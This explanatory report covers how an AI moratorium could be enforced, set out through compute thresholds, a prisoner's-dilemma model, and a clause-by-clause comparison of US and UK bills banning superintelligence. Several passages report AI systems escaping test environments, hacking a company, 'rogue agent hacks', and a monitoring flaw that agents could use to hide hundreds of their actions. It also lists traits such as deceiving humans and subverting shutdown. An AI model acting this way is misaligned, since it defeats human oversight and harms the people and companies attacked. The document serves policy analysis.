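# Enforcing an AI moratorium: penalties, prosecution and the legitimacy of coercion

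## What is an AI moratorium, and who could break it?

An AI moratorium is a binding halt to a defined kind of AI development, for either a set period or until certain conditions hold. Proposals typically cover the most capable general-purpose systems and would leave existing chatbots, diagnostic software and self-driving cars in use. Their supporters worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks, because they doubt that its makers could control it. Some developers would have strong reasons to carry on, so a moratorium needs enforcement, which means finding out who is breaking it and stopping or deterring them.

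People often use "moratorium", "ban" and "pause" interchangeably, but they call for different enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that is a moratorium in the strict sense. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The halt could end under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such a treaty needs inspectors, because the United States and China would not trust each other to comply, and it needs someone with the authority to decide whether the conditions for ending it have been met.

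A ban has no planned end, so someone has to enforce it indefinitely, while the banned technology probably gets cheaper to build. That calls for a permanent agency. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked for both a "PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill he unveiled later that month would create a Cabinet-level department, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

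In a voluntary pause, a developer stops some of its own work and may resume whenever it likes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Its stated aims, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), were better alignment and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from techtrenches.dev, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day when training starts. It grants that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A delay therefore probably did happen, but outsiders have nothing to enforce and no power to prolong it.

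As of early December 2026 no binding moratorium on advanced AI is in force. Companies have chosen to pause training, and six have signed a voluntary accord. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It suspended training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer, before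 it chose the longer delay in November. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a review committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the signatories set themselves deadlines of 31 December for hiring auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now argues that only legislation can secure compliance across the industry, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*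 (2026). But he wants the law to slow development, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What inspectors could measure

Definitions of superintelligence differ in ways that would matter to a court. Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Sanders, in the post that Axios quoted, meant a mind smarter than any human that can also operate beyond human control. A system with those abilities that obeyed its operators would meet Scher and colleagues' definition but arguably not Sanders's. The White House uses the term more loosely. An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord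 of the same day therefore concerns today's models, although its title may suggest otherwise.

These definitions would be of little use to an inspector. Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, and by the time a finished system met the definition, a halt would have failed. Proposals therefore restrict earlier work, mainly the training run, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. A run begins with pretraining, usually the longest stage, followed by shorter rounds of refinement called post-training. Both stages use compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations done on them. The size of a run is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses.

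Under the compute thresholds in the MIRI draft, any training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and any run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The upper limit is low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Sixteen of them running at half that rate would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴.

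Chips are easier to control than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, as are finished models. A chip is a physical object, so a supplier can refuse to hand it over and an inspector can count it. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips in one large data centre, which is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. The supply chain is also very narrow. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

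This approach becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three annually. If that continued for three years, a run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now, and the sixteen chips would finish it in under two months instead of four years. Authorities would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary computers, or else slow the research that makes training more efficient. The MIRI draft restricts some research, which is much harder to police than hardware because a good deal of it consists of people thinking and writing code. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised systems could be dangerous with little compute, and that controls give buyers a motive to smuggle chips or develop their own.

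### Four kinds of defector

A defector is anyone who does what the moratorium forbids. How hard defectors are to stop depends mostly on who controls the police where they operate.

An individual or small group is subject to ordinary criminal law. The MIRI threshold of sixteen H100s is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so the rules do not cover a hobbyist with a few graphics cards. A more serious group could rent chips from a cloud provider, but requiring providers to report large training jobs, an option that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would expose it. Compute rules are less useful against a group that steals and modifies a model or works on better algorithms. Tips about such a group are more likely to come from colleagues and informants. The pool of suspects is small, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the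 skills to contribute to the research they would restrict.

Companies are the most likely to have the means to break a moratorium, and they are also the easiest to enforce it against. They own or rent large buildings, and they have bank accounts, suppliers, shareholders and employees who might report violations. A government can fine a company, withdraw a licence, prosecute its executives or switch off its data centre. But a company can hide forbidden work among lawful work. The chips used to answer customers' questions with an existing model (called inference) can also train a new one, so an inspector who finds them has to establish what the company is using them for. A company might also move to a country with no moratorium, and its host government would then become the obstacle to enforcement.

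A state that has joined a treaty and cheats in secret controls its own police and courts, so domestic penalties are useless against it unless the government falls or changes its mind. Other states have to find the project from outside. They can trace chip shipments, monitor power consumption and listen to defectors who leave the country with documents. If they suspect a violation, they can also demand a challenge inspection, which the host is not allowed to refuse. If they find something, they can apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions.

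A state that never joined the moratorium has broken no promise and has no duty to admit inspectors, and it may run its AI project openly. The project could be easy to find, but the difficulty is getting the state to stop. Scher and colleagues propose first denying such states chips and chip-making equipment, then imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting the project. These measures work best before the state has a large stock of chips or can make its own.

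### Detect, attribute, stop, punish

Enforcement against any of them has four steps: detecting forbidden work, attributing it to whoever is responsible, stopping it, and punishing those behind it. Attribution matters because prosecutors need a defendant, and a state considering sanctions needs to know which government to impose them on. It can be difficult because a cluster of chips in a warehouse may belong to a shell company that rents it to a foreign client, with or without the government's knowledge.

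Detection can be hard even with the owner's cooperation, as a 2026 review of OpenAI's internal systems illustrates. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several flaws, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Counting chips is simpler than monitoring AI agents, but treaty inspectors would often face a host who wanted the inspection to fail.

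Stopping a prohibited training run in time matters more than stopping most crimes in time, because most crimes can be punished years later and the punishment still serves its purpose. The run produces a file that the developer can copy and move, and a superintelligence might leave its owner too powerful to punish, or leave nobody to do the punishing. The time available may be short. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

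### The incentive to defect

According to Scher and colleagues, developers who fear superintelligence but build towards it anyway are stuck in a collective action problem. A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates this. Two rivals, A and B, which could be companies or governments, each choose whether to hold back or race. A's payoff is listed first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
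|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B would both rather hold back together (3 each) than race together (1 each). But A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If anyone who races faces a penalty of size *F* with probability *q*, the average penalty for racing is *qF*. A's payoff from racing alone drops to 5 − *qF*, and once *qF* is greater than 2, A does better by holding back whatever B does. If the authorities catch one cheat in four, *F* has to exceed 8, which is more than the entire payoff from racing alone. If they catch four in five, *F* only has to exceed 2.5. If the average penalty is too small, say 1.5, A should hold back if B races but should still race if B holds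 back, so each side hopes to be the only cheat.

Early interruption reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors halt A's run with probability *s*, and A then gets the 3 it would have had by holding back. The expected gain from cheating on a partner who holds back falls from 2 to 2(1 − *s*). If inspectors halt three runs in four, the gain is 0.5, and an expected penalty just above 0.5 outweighs it. Interruption alone is never quite enough to deter cheating in this model, because a cheat who is caught still gets 3 and so loses nothing by trying.

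All this assumes that winning is worth something. If both sides instead believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, the payoff is −100 in every cell except the one where both hold back. A then has no reason to race if B holds back, so no penalty is necessary. If B races, A gets −100 whatever it does.

Few people are that certain. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and assume for simplicity that it is the same whether one side races or both do. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which falls below 3 once *p* passes about 2%. At 10% it is worth −5.5, so neither side would want to break an agreement that the other was keeping. But if A expects B to race anyway, the danger exists regardless, and A gains a little by racing too. Joint restraint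 and joint racing are therefore both stable. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, so proof that the rival is holding back does more good than a heavier penalty.

Some of the people involved reason this way. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him, according to Scher and colleagues. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which is the cell where A holds back and gets 0. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a different conclusion from the same fear in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless,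 and then as slowly as possible without losing.

His plan depends on Chinese leaders coming to see the danger in much the same way. In the game, a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would still expect 3.95 from racing alone, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Evidence that its rival was acting in good faith would only confirm that it would be racing alone, so the others would need a credible penalty or a good chance of stopping the run to make it comply.

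## What would the proposed laws make a crime, and how would they punish it?

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which sets a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, whose draft allows a life sentence. Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both would also criminalise precursors, meaning capabilities and research that could lead to superintelligence. In practice, most of the conduct the bills would punish falls under these precursor rules, and AI companies already do some of it.

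Earlier proposals with criminal penalties relied more on licensing. In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published an action plan commissioned by the US State Department. It recommended that Congress outlaw training models with more than a set amount of compute, require government permission for somewhat smaller training runs, and consider prison for people who published the weights of the most powerful models. A month later the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, released a model bill that would have required developers of frontier systems to get a federal permit and imposed civil and criminal liability for breaking the rules. Congress enacted neither proposal.

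### The US bill

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. When he and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the term broadly, as any system that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best current models arguably fit that description. The bill they introduced on 23 September seems narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that its text covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so matching it would no longer be enough.

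A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if people still outperformed it at most things. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example.

The precursor rules apply to systems much closer to existing ones. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, a phrase vague enough to cause problems for a prosecutor. The bill lists six such characteristics, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed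 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits. The funding ban would apply to investors, and the possession ban could apply to someone who had only downloaded a freely available model with a listed trait. Deployment includes a company's internal use. Otherwise, a developer could keep a dangerous system off the market and use it to build a stronger one.

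Critics and sponsors describe the bill's effect on present-day AI differently, but their accounts are compatible. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and to automate research on smarter AI. Both are listed traits, so by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. The bill would probably allow a simple customer-service chatbot but prohibit the strongest models from the largest developers in their present form.

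Developers might be able to keep such models by removing the forbidden traits. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. But Casar says in the press release that the bill would halt other dangerous capabilities immediately. Unless the law gave owners time to comply, a company could possess a banned system on the day the law took effect.

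The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports to mean systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the upper limit in the MIRI draft treaty. DeepSeek-R1 exceeds MIRI's limit but would fall below the bill's, which sixteen H100 chips would need about forty years to reach. The pause would therefore affect only large developers. The precursor rules seem to have no such threshold because they depend on what a system can do, so they could still cover a small laboratory that built a dangerous system cheaply. More efficient training would also weaken these rules less than it would weaken the pause.

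The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, whereas the halt under the MIRI treaty would last until there was evidence that researchers could align AI. A president who disliked the law could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules. A Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders could prolong it for years, as could a president who supported it.

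After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise on the rules. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. The bans on superintelligence and its precursors would remain after the pause, and developing advanced AI without a charter would also be a violation.

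#### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

According to the sponsors' summary, anyone who violates the pause or the prohibitions, or tries to evade them, would face up to twenty years in prison. The summary compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting independently of a company, could be imprisoned if they violate the law recklessly.

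Recklessness means taking a serious and unjustified risk. Suppose an executive approves a training run after her own staff have warned that the model may learn to automate AI research. If it does, she could be guilty even though she hoped it would not. The provision might not cover an engineer who carried out the run on her orders, because he made no decision, but it would cover a hobbyist who did the same thing alone.

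For companies, the sponsors propose what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes the introduced bill less dramatically, saying that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets associated with a violation.

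Whether the penalty is dissolution or only a ban on AI work would matter a great deal to a company like Google but hardly at all to one like Anthropic. Anthropic does little except develop and sell AI, so a ban would be close to dissolution, while Google would still have its advertising business. If the bill does provide for forced dissolution, a violation in one division could end a company with well over a hundred thousand employees, and a court would presumably hesitate before ordering dissolution.

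### The UK bill

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, drafted the UK bill. Its 42-clause draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from May 2026, so the version Sobel presented on 8 September may differ in places.

Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not compare machines with people, so the draft would allow a system that surpassed every human scientist but had no such power, and prohibit one of modest general ability that could reliably cripple the police.

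Clause 7 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. It is also an offence to engage in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Facilitation is the broader part, because it includes work designed to produce a material improvement in any of four "precursor skills":

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems;
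- manipulating people into acts that cause serious harm;
- acquiring enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff;
- developing or procuring high-risk technology, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and robots that could injure people.

The Home Secretary would have to specify these four in regulations and could add more with Parliament's approval. A system has a precursor skill only if it can use that skill independently, with people at most rubber-stamping its decisions or carrying out its instructions. An AI that helped a chemist design a weapon while the chemist stayed in charge would therefore not qualify, though it could under the US bill, which lists "uplift" to a human weapon designer as one of its traits.

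Clause 7 also rules out the defences that an AI company would be most likely to offer: that the work was meant to do good, that the company was following a voluntary safety code, or that the work was incidental to other research. This would criminalise some work that most people regard as useful. For example, security firms build AI agents that break into a client's network to find weaknesses before criminals do. A firm that deliberately trained an agent to get better at doing this unaided would be improving a precursor skill, and its good intentions would not be a defence.

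Under clause 8, reckless disregard requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The draft presumes a substantial risk wherever the work is materially connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill, which makes recklessness easier to prove. A court must take extra precautions into account, but only if they were designed to prevent a superintelligence rather than to manage one after it existed. A strong containment facility would therefore not count against a finding of recklessness, though clause 17 might allow a court to reduce the sentence because of it.

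Clause 9 makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence. Clause 14 covers "precursor accelerants", meaning research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list one such goal, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing, training or testing other AI systems. Anyone who intentionally pursued it would face the same maximum penalties as someone who built a superintelligence.

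"Material autonomy" separates this crime from ordinary use of AI tools. A system has it if it determines or materially influences the objectives or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A researcher who asks an AI to write code for an experiment she has designed commits no offence. If the AI chooses the experiment and runs it overnight, and she only reads the results afterwards, she may have committed one. The draft leaves an obvious loophole, because a manager could approve each stage with a click without understanding it. The definition of precursor skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the definition of automated research has no equivalent wording.

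#### Life sentences, fines and forfeiture

Clause 17 sets the punishment for development and deployment, and clause 18 extends it to precursor research. An individual can be imprisoned for any term up to life. The court must consider the offender's role and seniority, any steps taken to prevent or limit the risk, and cooperation with the authorities. "Seniority" includes shadow directors, who are people with no formal post whose instructions the board usually follows.

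A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever is greater. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses the same formula. The percentage gives the larger fine once turnover exceeds £180 million, so the fixed sum matters mainly for start-ups with few sales. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for the same company is about £2.7 million a day, or £1 billion over a year.

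The total could be even higher, because Clause 10 treats a continuing development or deployment offence as a new offence each day. Read literally, that might allow a separate fine of up to 10% of turnover for every day, which would make the 5% daily fine pointless. Parliament would probably have to choose between the two daily fines.

On conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of anything relevant to the offence that the offender used or produced in developing or running the system. This includes model weights, training data, source code, research records, chips and every copy. The court must then order the destruction of everything forfeited, except items that investigators need as evidence. The clause makes no exception for other people's property, so chips that a cloud provider rented to the offender without knowing about the offence could in principle be destroyed.

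Lesser offences would carry lighter penalties. A developer that failed to take official precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, would pay a fine at a level the Home Secretary would set later. Providers of AI chips would face civil penalties if they failed to keep records of their customers. Supplying false information, destroying records, obstructing an inspector or ignoring an order to stop work would each carry up to two years in prison. A developer that had already committed an offence punishable by life in prison might well prefer to destroy the evidence and risk another two years.

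#### Who would be liable, and who could come forward

Clause 22 extends liability far beyond executives. Anyone partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is treated as having committed it too. This could include the programmer, the investor and the technician who keeps the servers running. An individual has a defence only if she shows that she did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that she might be contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who knew what a project was for, argued against it in meetings and then did the work anyway could not use the defence. Under the US bill, as Tom's Guide describes it, she might face no prison term.

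The draft tries to balance this by encouraging people to report violations. Clause 23 requires the government to set up a scheme for self-reporting accidental results, open to those who had taken prescribed precautions. It also reduces the liability of anyone who gave useful information about another person's crime before being investigated for the same matter. Clause 24 requires anonymous channels for whistleblowers, immunity for those who acted in good faith and tried to prevent breaches, and criminal penalties for employers who retaliate.

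These protections have two gaps. The offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but the government would have six months to write the rules on self-reporting and whistleblowing. For up to three months, an engineer could be guilty of reckless development with no safe way to report it. The immunity also covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which contains the rule on individual liability. The development offences are in Parts 2 and 3, so a whistleblower charged directly under clause 7 might not be immune. Redrafting could fix both problems, as well as an error in clause 20, which attaches the fine for neglecting precautions to the wrong subsection.

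The offences would bind the Crown, so ministries and intelligence agencies would have no general exemption. The offences would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but an activity would count if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps took place there. A laboratory whose researchers designed and directed a training run in London would still be covered if it rented chips in Texas, but not if it moved the whole project abroad.

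### One project under both laws

The two bills would quite differently treat a company that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a programming assistant and later discovered that the assistant could do AI research on its own.

If the company did this in the United States during the pause, the training run would violate the law because of its size. Keeping the finished model would be a second violation, because the model would have a precursor trait, and using it in-house would be a third. The executives could go to prison if they had been reckless.

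In the United Kingdom the size of the run would not matter. The company had not set out to automate AI research, so clause 14 would not apply. Prosecutors might still try to prove reckless development. Models that improve at programming often improve at hacking too, and if this one had become materially better at breaking into computers, the law would presume that there had been a substantial risk. If the executives then let the assistant design its own successor without approving each stage, they would be committing intentional precursor research, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

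Under the US bill, whether something is a crime depends more on the system's size and traits, while under the UK draft it depends more on what people were trying to do with the system and how careful they were. A company can measure the size of a training run before it begins, which makes the US pause fairly easy to obey, but a system's traits may appear only after training. The UK approach is fairer to a developer who is surprised by a model, but it gives prosecutors the harder job of proving the developer's state of mind.

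### Bills that stop short of banning superintelligence

Three other bills before Congress would restrict AI in ways that a moratorium might use, though none would ban superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025. It would prohibit Americans from trading AI technology with China or doing AI research with Chinese partners. The bill relies on the penalties in existing export-control law, under which a wilful violation carries up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. That is the same maximum prison term that Sanders and Casar chose, and it already applies to export violations involving AI chips. Hawley's bill would not limit what American companies could build at home.

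Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to give it information about their advanced systems, including details of training and design. According to the text on Congress.wiki, no one could deploy an advanced system commercially without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The minimum for a full year would be $365 million, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. A large developer could afford that, although a court could set a higher fine. The bill's prohibition applies to deployment, so a company that complied could go on training more powerful models.

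Sanders's March 2026 bill instead targets new data centres. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, companies could not start, continue or upgrade large AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI safety reviews, workers' protections, community approval and the environment. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and the Commerce Department would block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The bill creates no criminal penalty of its own. It would slow the growth of computing power, but data centres already running could still train new models.

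| Bill | What it would forbid | Heaviest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US, Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits and, for a time, work on systems of 10²⁵ FLOP or more | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty"; forfeiture | In committee |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, draft of May 2026) | Intentional or reckless development, deployment, and automated AI research | Life in prison; fine of £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines; forfeiture and destruction | Presented to the Commons in September |
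| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (US, Hawley) | AI trade and research with China | 20 years in prison for wilful breach, under export-control law | In committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US, Hawley and Blumenthal) | Deploying advanced AI without taking part in federal evaluation | Fine of at least $1 million a day | In committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (US, Sanders) | Building or upgrading large AI data centres | No criminal penalty of its own | No progress since introduction |

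### Prospects, and Casar's narrower ban

None of the American bills is likely to pass in its present form. All of them lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill's central idea may outlast it. A wider AI bill includes an evaluation programme with the same name in the same department, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican.

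The superintelligence ban is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump has said his administration will only encourage superintelligence. The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate of regulation who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

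Casar has acknowledged another objection, raised partly by the technology industry, that a mandatory pause at home makes little sense without an international agreement. To address this, the bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement and to make export controls part of the effort. The UK draft goes further by requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. Neither provision would protect developers that stop work from competition by foreign rivals that continue.

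In Britain, bills from backbench MPs seldom become law unless the government supports them or gives them time for debate. Sobel's bill would also give the Home Secretary a great deal of work, including making regulations on precursor skills and reviewing a safety assessment every six months. A government could adopt parts of the bill without accepting life sentences. The register of companies that supply AI chips, for example, would be useful under a much milder law.

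Casar is now looking for a bill that could pass. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Reason reports that he then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. The day before his post, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

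A narrower bill would avoid arguments about whether a chatbot that can deceive people is on the way to superintelligence. If Casar kept it as short as he suggests, it would also leave out the new department, probably the part Republicans would like least. But it would need to define self-improvement. The September bill uses the term only once and does not define it, according to Reason. Casar pointed to that bill when asked on the podcast how a ban would work.

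The ban's reach would depend on its wording. If it used Common Dreams' description of recursive self-improvement, AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, a company could probably comply by keeping its researchers involved. It could still use AI to write code and run experiments, and its progress might hardly slow. If Casar instead copied the September bill's phrase "automate or greatly accelerate", the ban could cover the way leading companies already work, and they would fight it about as hard as they would fight the full bill. The UK draft's test, prior human approval of each material stage, falls between the two. It would need a rule against approvals given without thought.

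## Could a prosecutor prove the crime in court?

A prosecutor would eventually face the same difficulty as Casar in defining self-improvement. In both countries a conviction for a serious crime requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, and the prosecution normally has to prove both beyond reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks the accused is probably guilty should still vote to acquit. A regulator seeking a civil fine usually only has to show that a breach was more likely than not.

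A law can define the act by its result (someone has built a superintelligence), by a capability (a system can do something on a list) or by an input (a training run used more than a set number of FLOP). The Sanders-Casar bill uses all three. The UK draft bases its offences on results and capabilities and treats compute mainly as something to monitor.

### Proving that a system is a superintelligence

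To convict someone of operating a superintelligence under the UK draft, prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that the system could defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Letting the system try would be unsafe, and if it succeeded, the courts might be unable to hold a trial. Experts would instead have to infer its abilities from tests in a sealed environment, and the defence would call its own experts to explain why a simulated police network is easier to break into than a real one.

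The US definition, a system that beats human performance in most domains, requires someone to list the domains and choose which humans to compare the system with. The choice of humans matters because a system might outscore the average adult on 70 tests out of 100 but outscore specialists on only 20. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range became unacceptable. Developers would need to know the answer before they started training.

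Courts would convict few innocent people under a definition of this kind. But it would not cover developers who have not yet succeeded, and they are the ones a halt is meant to stop. A company's lawyers might also advise evading the definition by splitting the abilities among several systems, none of which would meet it alone.

A company that found a real loophole in a criminal ban would win in court, because the accused gets the benefit of the doubt when a statute remains ambiguous after a judge has tried the usual methods of interpretation. Some supporters of a ban think this worry about wording is misplaced. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons don't depend on a text without loopholes, since governments watch the supply of fissile material and answer cheating with sanctions or air strikes, whatever the cheat's lawyers say. That reasonably describes how states treat each other, but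 not how criminal courts treat defendants. Supporters also reply that campaigners can ask for a ban without drafting it, just as people can ask for a ban on assault rifles without defining one, but somebody would still have to write the definition before a court could use it.

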